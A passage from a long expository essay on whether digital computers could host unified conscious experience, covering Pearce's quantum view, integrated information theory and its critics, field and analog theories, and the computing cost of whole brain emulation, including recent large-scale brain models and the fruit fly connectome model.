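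| Qubits | Memory for an exact state |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64 GiB |
| 40 | 16 TiB |
| 45 | 512 TiB |
| 50 | 16,384 TiB |
| 60 | about 16.8 million TiB |

The work grows as well, because each operation on a qubit generally changes all the stored numbers.

De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues reported the first full simulation of 50 qubits in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). They ran it on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that can perform about a billion billion calculations a second. The 16,384 processor units they used had 2,048 TiB of memory, an eighth of what they needed to store the state at 16 bytes per number. They made it fit by storing each number in 2 bytes, which made most calculations somewhat less precise.

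JUPITER can simulate 47 qubits at full precision. In 2019, *Benchmarking Supercomputers with the Jülich Universal Quantum Computer Simulator* gave 45 as the limit for the supercomputers it tested. Better hardware adds few qubits because each additional qubit doubles the memory required.

Suppose, very generously, that one qubit could represent a neuron. The exact state of 392 entangled neurons would then take more than 10¹²⁰ bits, which Pearce gives as the most information the accessible universe could hold. A human brain has vastly more than 392 neurons, so no digital computer will ever exactly simulate an arbitrary quantum state of a whole brain.

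The state may not be arbitrary, though, and simulation takes much less computation when there is little entanglement. With no entanglement, each qubit has its own state, which takes two numbers to describe, so 50 qubits need 100 numbers instead of about 10¹⁵. De Raedt and colleagues describe methods for the cases in between. Tensor networks break a state with limited entanglement into small connected pieces, and researchers have used them to calculate a small fraction of the numbers describing systems of up to 100 qubits. Another method cuts a calculation into independent parts wherever an operation would entangle two qubits. It has handled 64 qubits on modest hardware, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of cuts.

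Because of decoherence, a brain seems to be one of the quantum systems that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. If superpositions of firing neurons vanish after 10⁻²⁰ seconds and have no organised effect on later spikes, a classical model with suitable random noise is enough. Pearce can't easily accept this, because he thinks quantum binding evolved by helping animals to survive, and it could help them only by changing what they did. He should therefore expect a purely classical emulation to predict some spikes or actions that differ from the brain's by more than its normal variability. Researchers could look for such errors without interferometry, but they would have to rule out ordinary causes, such as a missing type of cell, before attributing the errors to missing quantum binding.

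In Pearce's view, even an efficient and accurate quantum simulation would not give a digital computer unified experience. When JUPITER simulated 50 entangled qubits, it stored the numbers describing them in separate memory chips, which were no more entangled than usual. Pearce's view implies that the computer calculated a unified state without being in one. He allows that future quantum computers might have unified experiences, though he doubts that these would include pleasure or pain.

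Vinding pointed out that people can doubt digital minds without accepting the quantum part of the theory. They might agree that a unified mind needs a unified physical state but look for it elsewhere, such as in the brain's electromagnetic field.

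## Integrated information theory and other views on which hardware decides

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, also makes unity depend on the physical system, but it doesn't require quantum coherence. According to IIT, a system is a single subject if its parts affect one another in a way that no division of the system preserves. Ordinary neurons can meet this condition, but Tononi and his colleagues argue that a conventional computer can't, even if it runs a perfect model of a brain.

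Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start with properties that they think every experience has, then ask what a physical system would need in order to match each one. Two of these properties bear directly on binding. An experience is unitary, so someone who looks at a bedroom doesn't have one experience of its left side and another of its right. It is also definite, in that it contains certain things and nothing more or less. Their answers all concern cause-effect power, which is the ability to make a difference and to be affected in turn. To match the unity of experience, a system must have cause-effect power as a whole, beyond what its separate parts have, and to match its definiteness, the system must have a definite border.

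### Measuring integration in two and three units

Suppose two units, A and B, are each on or off, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains a fairly simple way to measure how much they depend on each other. The method is to set A at random, hold B at its present state, and measure how uncertain B's next state becomes. B copies A, so it is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Swapping A and B gives the same result. If each unit copied its own previous state instead, both figures would be 0, and A and B would be two separate systems.

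Aaronson adds the two figures. The current version of IIT requires influence in both directions, so a simplified score can use the smaller figure instead, which gives the pair a score of 1.

Now add a third unit, C, which copies A but affects nothing. There are three ways to divide the system in two:

| Division | Influence from left to right | Influence from right to left | Smaller figure |
|---|---|---|---|
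| A and BC | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| B and AC | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| C and AB | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

The theory scores a system by the division that makes the least difference, because a system isn't a whole if dividing it somewhere has little effect. Here that division separates C from A and B, so the three units together score 0. The pair AB still scores 1. Under IIT's exclusion rule, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest score, called a complex, is conscious. A and B would therefore form a very simple subject that excludes C. In an example from *System Integrated Information* (2022), eight units split into three complexes of five units, two units and one unit.

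The full calculation covers causes as well as effects, allows divisions into more than two parts, and corrects for the size of the parts. It must be repeated for different definitions of the units and the time step, since the theory selects whichever level of detail gives the highest score.

IIT now uses two quantities that older versions combined. System integrated information, written φs, is used to select one system from the candidates. Φ measures how much structure the selected system has. It adds up the contributions of all the groups of units that have irreducible causes and effects of their own, and of the overlaps between those causes and effects. Tononi and Boly identify this whole structure with the experience. The overlaps, called relations, are supposed to bind the contents of the experience. If the groups of neurons for red and for square had causes and effects involving some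 of the same neurons, that overlap might join the colour to the shape. Tononi and Boly say that work on how the theory accounts for objects is still under way.

### A small computer that imitates an integrated system

The states that a system goes through don't determine its Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives the example of a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. Three circuits can do this job and go through the same sequence of overall states, but their internal connections differ, and so do their cause-effect structures.

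Findlay, Marshall, Tononi and colleagues (2024) applied this point to computer simulation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper mainly about free will, describes their example. The system to be simulated has four logic gates, called P, Q, R and S. Each gate is an on-off unit whose next state depends on its inputs. Together they form a single complex with many irreducible causes and effects.

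The computer that simulates them has 117 gates. Some form memory registers, which store values, and others form a clock, which keeps the machine in step. It is a stored-program computer, so its memory holds the rules for P, Q, R and S as data. Four on-off gates have 16 possible states, so listing what follows each state takes 16 × 4 = 64 bits. Like Turing's universal machines, the computer can simulate a different system of four gates if the list is changed.

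With the right program, the computer does everything that PQRS does. But the computer as a whole has a φs of 0. Only small parts, such as the registers and the clock, have a φs above 0, and their cause-effect structures are trivial. By the theory's standards, PQRS has one subject, while the much larger computer that simulates it is a collection of fragments. Tononi and his colleagues call such fragments "ontological dust", which is close to Pearce's "mind-dust".

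A clock is one reason why a computer might split into separate parts in this way. It drives the other gates but has to keep ticking whatever they do. Like unit C, it has only a one-way connection with the rest, though in the opposite direction, so separating it from them loses no integrated information. Memory that holds a fixed program has the same effect, because the processor reads it without changing it.

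Running a different program changes the digits in memory but not which gates drive which, so the fragments have the same structures whatever the machine simulates. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does, and that a computer could possibly simulate all the neurons in a person's brain without having that person's experience. In the two-table method, the entries for red and square affect each other only through the processor. This is decisive in IIT because its measure is based on the physical parts and their direct effects on one another.

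The result for 117 gates was calculated, but its extension to real computers is an argument from their general design. Nobody has calculated φs for a laptop. *Consciousness* (2014) presented only a suspicion that a computer running a brain model would break into many small complexes, and attributed this to each gate having few connections in digital circuits. That can't be the whole explanation, because some very sparsely connected circuits have enormous Φ.

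According to Tononi and Boly, large language models are not conscious either. In a typical model, information flows in one direction through the layers, so φs would be 0 even if someone built the network as a physical circuit. In practice, the network's units also exist only as numbers in a computer. They think machines may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything.

### Why silicon itself is not the problem

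IIT does not require neurons for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its causal structure were very similar to a biological brain's. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, might provide such a structure. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, reports Tononi and Koch's claim that a neuromorphic device with a brain's connectivity and dynamics would be conscious, but an equally capable emulation on a conventional computer would not.

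However, hardware called neuromorphic would not necessarily pass. SpiNNaker runs its model neurons as stored numbers on conventional processors, so it would presumably break up as other computers do. To pass, a chip would need a separate physical part for each neuron, with these parts directly affecting one another in both directions. *Only what exists can cause* does not address fully neuromorphic computers, so its conclusions about the 117-gate machine don't extend to them.

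Replacing a serial computer with a large cluster wouldn't help either. More processors can update more neurons at once, but each still has a clock and a stored program, and they exchange signals over a network that the brain model doesn't control. IIT therefore implies that parallel processing alone doesn't unify anything, a conclusion Pearce reaches for a different reason.

Tononi could accept the first stage of Chalmers's replacement argument, in which chips replace neurons one by one, as long as each chip acts as a single unit with the same connections. He would reject the second stage, in which one worker does the work of all the chips. On his view, the unified subject would disappear at that stage without any change in what the system reported, which Chalmers finds too strange to accept. Tononi and Boly think reports and behaviour are the wrong place to look for experience.

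Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to defend functionalism on IIT's own terms. They agree that consciousness must depend on a system's intrinsic structure and not on how an observer chooses to describe it. But they think that analysing a computer gate by gate already involves choosing a description, and that the system's real units might be combinations of many hardware elements. They also question exclusion. If a system can be conscious at more than one level of detail, an emulation could have a unified experience at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever its transistors were doing.

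Kanai and Ma's first point is less damaging than it sounds, because IIT already requires searching over different ways of grouping the hardware. A critic has to show that some grouping of a computer's gates scores higher than the gates themselves, and Kanai and Ma don't identify one. Their second point is stronger, because IIT relies heavily on exclusion to rule out emulations, and exclusion is the least obvious of its starting points. A person may be sure that they have one experience now without being able to tell whether some part of their brain has another.

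### Simple circuits with enormous Φ

Aaronson accepts that integration might be necessary for consciousness but denies that it could be enough. He describes a system of n numbers, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. At each step, the system treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. CD and DVD players use this kind of arithmetic to correct errors. No matter how the numbers are divided into two groups, each group affects the other as much as it can.

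The definition of Φ that Aaronson used was ambiguous for this system, so he changed the system slightly and found that

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

With 1,000 numbers and a prime near a million, log₂ p is about 20, so Φ is about 10,000 bits, half of the system's information. With 10¹⁴ numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. The system only evaluates polynomials, and Aaronson thinks it is absurd to call it more conscious than a person. Each number here depends on all the others, which would be hard to implement with real logic gates, but he says circuits whose gates each have only a few inputs can achieve much the same integration.

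Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further. His reply, quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, was that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is on when an odd number of its inputs are on. Aaronson estimates that such a grid's Φ grows as the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would give a Φ of about 1,000.

Tononi offered several reasons to trust the theory over common sense. He noted that people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He argued that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience of many places and the distances between them, and that a grid has causal relations with the same layout. He also pointed out that the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet people who lose it remain conscious. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few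 connections with one another.

Aaronson replied that we use clear cases to decide what a word means. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, we replace the thermometer. He also found the appeal to the cerebellum inconsistent, because Tononi treats it as known that the cerebellum is unconscious but doesn't let anyone else treat it as known that a grid is unconscious. This criticism is fair, but the evidence still has some value because it shows that the experiences people can report hardly depend on the cerebellum, and IIT gives a reason for that. The evidence doesn't rule out that the cerebellum has experience of its own.

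At the time, Aaronson thought that a single line of gates would have a tiny Φ. A recent theorem gives a very different picture for gates in a closed ring. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studied a ring of N units in which each takes the XOR of itself and its next two neighbours. He proved that, if N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the whole ring has a higher φs than any part of it. It is therefore a complex. When every unit is on, its Φ is at least

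2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N)/(2N) − 1

where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down. For 20 units this comes to 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻²⁰/40, or about 27 million. For 40 units it is about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. The proof uses the definitions of IIT's current version, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. Aaronson's estimates concerned an older quantity that depended on the weakest division, as φs does now, so the two results don't conflict. But the present Φ, which is meant to measure the amount of consciousness, is huge even for a ring that a student could build in an afternoon.

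Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, offer a partial defence. They think high Φ shouldn't be equated with a lot of consciousness. An inactive grid never changes state, so its experience would never change and would consist only of empty space. Before comparing the grid with a person, they would consider how much the contents of its experience vary over time and how complicated they are. Mayeux's ring is similar, because the XOR of three units that are on is 1, so every unit stays on for ever.

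This makes the conclusion less extreme, but the ring would still be a subject and the emulation would not. Mayeux proved that the ring is a complex in every state, including states that do change. Twenty XOR gates would have a unified experience of some kind, while a computer that could discuss the red square and the blue circle would have none. Someone who finds this incredible has a reason to doubt IIT's conclusion about computers too, since both follow from the same definitions. *AI and Consciousness* draws the more practical lesson that, if IIT is true, people could easily design AI systems with as much consciousness as they liked.

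### What the evidence for IIT supports

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response across the scalp. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and is much more uniform. A number called the perturbational complexity index measures how widespread and varied the response is, and doctors have used it to assess brain-injured patients who cannot respond.

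Barrett and colleagues regard this as a real achievement that IIT inspired, but they point out that other theories, such as global workspace theory, can arguably explain it too. The index isn't Φ or an approximation of it. An approximation needs a known limit on its error, and nobody can set one because Φ is not well defined for a brain. Its formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. A neuron that has just fired can't fire again for a moment, so if a model records only "firing" or "silent", what a silent neuron does next also depends on how recently it fired. This problem varies with the level of detail, and the theory requires a search over all levels. No one has computed Φ for any realistic model of a physical system.

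This weakens both sides of the comparison between brains and computers. IIT's supporters have good reasons to expect that the cortex is highly integrated and that a computer is not, but they have exact results only for small networks of idealised gates. Researchers are sharply divided over the theory. In 2023 more than a hundred signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, while others, including Barrett and colleagues, want to repair it.

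IIT is hard to test. If people who were plainly awake and talking consistently had a low complexity index, that would count against IIT, although its supporters could blame the index. A computer's report that it was conscious would not count against the theory. Critics also raise a more general objection, the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback, engineers can build one without feedback that gives the same responses over a limited period. Under IIT the second network has a φs of 0, yet no test of behaviour could distinguish the two. Tononi and Boly answer that the theory has to be validated in humans, whose experience we know about, before anyone extends it to machines. That is reasonable, but IIT's conclusion about computers is then still an extrapolation from humans.

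### Electromagnetic fields

When neurons fire, electric charges move and create an electromagnetic field. The contributions of many neurons add up to a single field that extends through the brain. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden has argued since the early 2000s that consciousness is the information in this field. Separate neurons respond to the colour and the shape of a red square, but the field at any point reflects both. He also thinks the field affects behaviour by slightly altering the voltage of neurons that are already close to firing.

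Barrett and colleagues find a field theory attractive for a different reason. Fundamental physics describes the world in terms of continuous fields, whereas IIT needs separate units that change in steps. They suggest that IIT could be rewritten for fields. Neurons would then be the scaffolding that allows the brain's field to become complex.

Computers also produce electromagnetic fields, but engineers design chips so that stray fields don't change the stored bits, and a program runs correctly only if they succeed. On McFadden's view, a field that plays no part in the computation can't be the mind of the system that performs it. This applies to serial and parallel computers and to most neuromorphic chips. On his view, a machine could have a mind if its components influenced one another through their shared field.

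The theory could be tested if experimenters could change or cancel the brain's own field without altering the firing of its neurons. McFadden would expect experience to change. If people noticed nothing and behaved normally, that would count heavily against the theory. Patients in MRI scanners have normal experiences inside very strong magnetic fields, but this is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a steady magnetic field exerts no force on charges that aren't moving.

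A field also creates a new problem because it has no natural edge at the skull. The fields of two people in the same room overlap, yet the people don't share one mind. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy call this the boundary problem. A theory must explain where one experience ends and another begins, as well as how the contents of each experience join. In 2023 they proposed that these boundaries are set by the field's topology, meaning the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. A soap film can pinch off to form a closed bubble with a definite inside. Similarly, parts of the brain's field might close off from the rest, and each closed region would be one subject.

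Exclusion is IIT's solution to the same problem, but it sets the border by comparing overlapping systems, so a small change in distant wiring could move it. The border of a closed region in a field would depend only on the field in and around that region. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's proposal would allow any hardware whose field formed the right kind of region to host a unified experience, though in a computer there would be no reason for that region to match what the program represents. Evidence against the proposal would be detailed measurements of awake brains that found no such regions, or found that they appeared and disappeared without any relation to what people reported. Nobody has yet measured the brain's field in enough detail to check.

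### Physical quantities that digital machines ignore

A chip treats any voltage within one range as a 1 and any voltage within another as a 0, so the exact voltage makes no difference to the program. In 2022 the philosophers Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley argued that this could prevent digital machines from having coherent experiences, if panpsychism is true. Panpsychism is the view that basic physical things have some simple form of experience. They suggest that, if this view is true, a complex experience needs physical quantities that combine in a way that fits its content.

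An analog device represents a larger quantity with more of something, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. Digital codes lack this relation. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a change of one unit flips all four digits. If each digit had a tiny experience, all four experiences would change completely even though the quantity had changed by only one unit. Brains may be more like the thermometer, since many neurons fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger.

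Under this argument, analog neuromorphic chips could have a unified experience, but digital chips could not, however many processors they had. The argument depends on panpsychism, which many philosophers reject, and on the brain being analog in the relevant way, though a single spike is nearly all-or-none. The argument would fail if neuroscientists found that the brain's code, like a digital chip's, does not depend on exact quantities, and that people's experience is no less coherent as a result.

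Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman argued in 2012 that the correspondence between a digital computer and the network of neurons it simulates is only partial, and that someone outside the machine has to choose how to read it. In their view, an experience is a path that a system's activity takes through its possible states, and the path must belong to the system itself. A brain's activity moves continuously from one state to the next, whereas a computer's simulated neurons jump between stored values, and while the processor works on one neuron the others don't change. Fekete and Edelman concluded that only open, analog systems that change continuously in time could be conscious.

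The chip is also a physical object whose voltages change continuously, as Turing's remark about discrete-state machines implies. Fekete and Edelman object that these changes don't follow the path of the simulated brain. That is true, but a functionalist will reply that the path through simulated states is what matters, and the argument from noise suggests that a digital machine can follow it closely enough. Evidence that perception advances in separate steps would weaken the case for continuity, while evidence that tiny continuous variations in neural activity reliably changed what people experienced would strengthen it. Kanai and Ma argue more generally that anyone who thinks a simulation leaves something out must specify what it is and why consciousness depends on it.

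The table shows whether, under each theory, a machine that reproduced a brain's processing could also have that brain's unified experience. "Neuromorphic chip" here means a chip with a physical component for each neuron.

| Theory | Serial computer | Parallel digital cluster | Neuromorphic chip | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes, if it keeps the brain's causal organisation | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
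| Pearce's quantum conjecture | No | No | No, if it works classically | Yes, through coherent states |
| IIT | No, it breaks into fragments | No, for the same reason | Yes, if its physical connections match the brain's | Yes |
| McFadden's field theory | No, its field plays no part in the computation | No, for the same reason | Only if its parts interact through their field | Yes |
| Arvan and Maley | No | No | Possibly, if it is analog | Yes |
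| Fekete and Edelman | No | No | Possibly, if it is analog and changes continuously | Yes |

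## What running a whole brain emulation takes

A serial machine can give the same results as a parallel network, but it takes longer. How much longer depends mostly on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody yet knows.

### From groups of neurons to proteins

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computation an emulation would need at several levels of detail. They multiplied the number of quantities a model tracks by how often it updates them and how many operations each update takes. Their estimates for one second of brain time start at 10¹⁵ operations and rise to 10³⁰ for a model that follows proteins and 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules.

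The lowest figure, 10¹⁵ operations per second, is for a model that groups neurons into 100 million populations with 10¹³ connections. It assumes one operation per connection, 100 times a second. A model with a separate unit for every neuron has about 10¹⁵ connections, and updating them all 1,000 times a second takes 10¹⁸ operations per second. (Sandberg and Bostrom's table allows ten operations per update, which would make it 10¹⁹, but the estimates are rough.) Dividing each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, to follow the voltage along its branches, raises the figure to 10²².

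The highest estimates are for models that simulate chemistry. Tracking a hundred metabolic substances in every compartment takes 10²⁵ operations. Tracking a thousand kinds of protein and other molecules, each with a hundred possible states or locations, takes 10³⁰. This second model has no more neurons than the 10¹⁸ model, but it tracks 10²¹ quantities and updates them every microsecond. Most of the range therefore reflects uncertainty about what matters inside cells.

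According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ were the most plausible. The roadmap also lists Tuszynski's estimate of 10²⁸, which treats the protein units of microtubules as bits that switch within nanoseconds. That estimate is relevant only if microtubules compute, as Penrose and Hameroff propose.

### On one processor

Suppose that a single processor does 10¹⁰ useful operations a second. This is slightly generous, since a fast desktop processor ticks about five billion times a second. Dividing each estimate by 10¹⁰ gives the time the processor needs for one second of brain time:

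| What the model tracks | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 28 hours |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 3.2 years |
| Voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 32,000 years |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 32 million years |
| States and locations of proteins | 10³⁰ | 3.2 trillion years |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ years |

At 10¹⁸, a glance of a fifth of a second at the red square and the blue circle would take more than seven months.

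The machine could save much of this time by processing a connection only when a spike passes along it, as existing simulators do. In a model with 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, where each neuron fires seven times a second, each second of brain time requires 7 × 10¹⁴ spike deliveries to synapses and nearly 10¹⁴ neuron updates. If each delivery or update takes ten operations, the processor needs about nine days to simulate that second. The estimates for chemical models leave less room for such savings, because molecules keep moving between spikes.

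A strictly serial machine could not keep up with a human brain even with such a shortcut. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, each operation must finish in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. Light travels about 0.3 nanometres in that time, the width of a few atoms, so a value stored farther away could not reach the processor in time. Even at 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, light would travel less than half a micrometre per operation. The machine could fetch values in advance, but it would then be doing several things at once and would no longer be strictly serial.

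### What parallel machines have done

Large projects therefore divide the work among many processors. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that by June 2026 five supercomputers could do 10¹⁸ operations a second on a standard benchmark. The fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The more cautious of Sandberg and Bostrom's projections was that a billion-dollar project could reach 10¹⁸ by about 2023, which was close, and 10²² by about 2049.

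*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at Fudan University in Shanghai. It has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. About four times as many spikes took less than twice as long, so a large part of the running time doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

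Earlier models of this kind were smaller and slower. A companion paper, *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), lists a run on Japan's K computer that simulated only 1.86 billion neurons and took 2,481 seconds per simulated second. This comparison somewhat overstates the Fudan model's advantage, because the K computer updated its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds and the Fudan model updates them every millisecond. After one simulated second, the Fudan model's voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with a much finer step, and the error tends to grow. A step this coarse also risks false synchrony.

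In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (September 2026) reported a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which ran on most of LineShine. They measured how efficiently the model used the machine rather than how its speed compared with a brain's.

Other projects have simulated fewer neurons in more detail. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and several Japanese partners announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, and GeekWire reported that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as this model, so simulating one at the same detail and speed would take roughly 10,000 Fugakus.

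In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) project that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. Setting up a huge network can take a long time, so they had each GPU build its own share without communicating with the others. This cut the set-up time for a model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex from 686 seconds to 55.5. They ran another network, of up to about 230 million neurons, on up to 1,024 GPUs of an Italian supercomputer. To estimate how much memory larger networks would need, they had a few processors build their shares as if the rest of the machine were there. They based the JUPITER projection on such tests.

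Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had already demonstrated a network of this size on JUPITER, but the team's paper only projects it. The team does not seem to have reported the full run by early December 2026, so its speed is unknown.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds per second of brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain scale, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 118.8 |
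| Human brain scale, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | About 15 |

A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

### Why processors spend their time waiting

LineShine can do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of spiking neurons. But Feng and colleagues' model ran at only 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1% of the theoretical maximum for the part of the machine it used. LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical maximum on the standard benchmark, which reuses the data it fetches many times.

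The difference comes from how little arithmetic a spike needs. When a spike reaches a synapse in a simple model, the processor adds one number to the receiving neuron's input, but first it has to look up which neuron that is, how strong the synapse is and how long the signal should take. Each neuron's targets are scattered, so the processor keeps jumping between distant parts of memory. If each synapse takes up 8 bytes, as in the roadmap, 7 × 10¹⁴ deliveries mean fetching at least 5.6 million gigabytes per second of brain time.

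In the design Turing described, the memory is separate from the unit that does the arithmetic, so all this data has to travel between them, which constrains emulation. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) report that processors spend most of their time waiting for data in simulations of this kind. They tested chips on which every small processor has its own memory beside it, using a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Four of these chips ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time. The best published results they list for conventional hardware are about 1.9 times for ordinary processors and 3.7 times for a GPU.

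When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the same model over eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time. The neurons needed so little arithmetic that the extra processors didn't make up for the extra distance signals had to travel. A human-sized model would have to be spread over many chips because it cannot fit on a few. The roadmap's spiking network would need 8,000 terabytes of memory, more than JUPITER's roughly 5,100. LineShine has about 13,000, but a model of metabolism would need a million.

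Links between chips are much slower than those within them. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives 900 gigabytes a second for the connection between the two halves of each JUPITER processor unit. A network link between nodes carries 25 gigabytes a second. Sending spikes over such links is also inefficient. The links work best with messages of several thousand bytes, but in Feng and colleagues' model, the average message was 357 bytes long and had to reach thousands of other processes.

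It helps somewhat that a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre. Feng and colleagues' program uses this delay to send many spikes early and bundle those going the same way, while still having them take effect at the right simulated moment. The whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with a more conventional method.

Moving data also takes energy. On Schöfmann and colleagues' chips, delivering one spike to one synapse took about 13 billionths of a joule. At 7 × 10¹⁴ deliveries a second, a human-sized model running in real time would use about 9 megawatts, not counting traffic between distant chips, compared with about 20 watts for a brain.

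### A model as large as a brain

None of these models is a copy of anyone's brain. The Fudan model comes closest, since Lu and colleagues based it on scans of one of the paper's authors. But the scans divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, and one such cube of cortex contains about 830,000 of the model's neurons. The scans show how much grey matter each cube contains and roughly how strongly it connects to other cubes, but not the direction of those connections. The program then wired individual neurons at random to match those figures. If the author remembers that Ann gave Ben the book, the scans don't show which synapses hold that memory, and the model doesn't have them.

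Lu and colleagues also adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model matched the author's brain activity at rest, as measured by changes in blood oxygen. The average correlation was 0.93, but the model had been fitted to this activity, so the figure doesn't measure how well it predicts. In a harder test, the author rated pictures. The researchers supplied the activity of the region where visual signals first reach the cortex, and the model had to produce the rest. The correlation averaged 0.53 across the brain. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the model is a simulation, because it reproduces some of the brain's output without reproducing the connections that caused it.

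The model also leaves out delays between neurons and all learning, and gives each neuron at most about 1,000 incoming synapses, though a real neuron can have 10,000. Lu and colleagues say limited bandwidth kept them from reaching a realistic scale and precision, so the hardware limits also make the model less biologically realistic.

Feng and colleagues save memory by recreating synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, their program generates its connections from a random-number formula that always gives the same result for that neuron. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 144 nodes. The method works because the connections are random and never change. A real person's synapses follow no such formula and change as the person learns, so a faithful copy would need much more memory than a random network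 of the same size.

Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, making the same distinction. Nowotny said researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain, but cannot make simulations of the brain.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is a much better test of emulation, since researchers have mapped its brain synapse by synapse. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, from 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Even a serial machine is fast enough for a brain this size. Updating every synapse 1,000 times per simulated second takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the processor in the earlier calculation would run the emulation at about a fifth of real speed. If it updated only the synapses that carried a spike, it could probably run in real time.

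Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits the next one. The researchers assumed the rest, giving every neuron the same electrical properties and using a single number for the whole brain to convert synapse counts into connection strengths.

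Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons caused activity to spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Researchers also used the model to identify neurons that respond to taste or are needed for feeding in living flies, as well as a circuit for grooming the antennae. The wiring evidently determines a good deal of what a fly's brain does. However, feeding and grooming involve fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles, so the wiring may matter more there than elsewhere. The model also has no activity until someone stimulates it, unlike a living brain, which is always active.

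In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain map stopped at the neck, so it didn't include the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move a fly's legs. The engineers had to decide which of the brain's output neurons stood for which movement, and other software then worked out how the legs should move. The walking therefore came from that software as much as from the brain model. The demonstration shows that a brain model can steer a body in a continuing loop of sensing and acting, but it isn't evidence that the simulated fly moves for the same reasons a real fly does.

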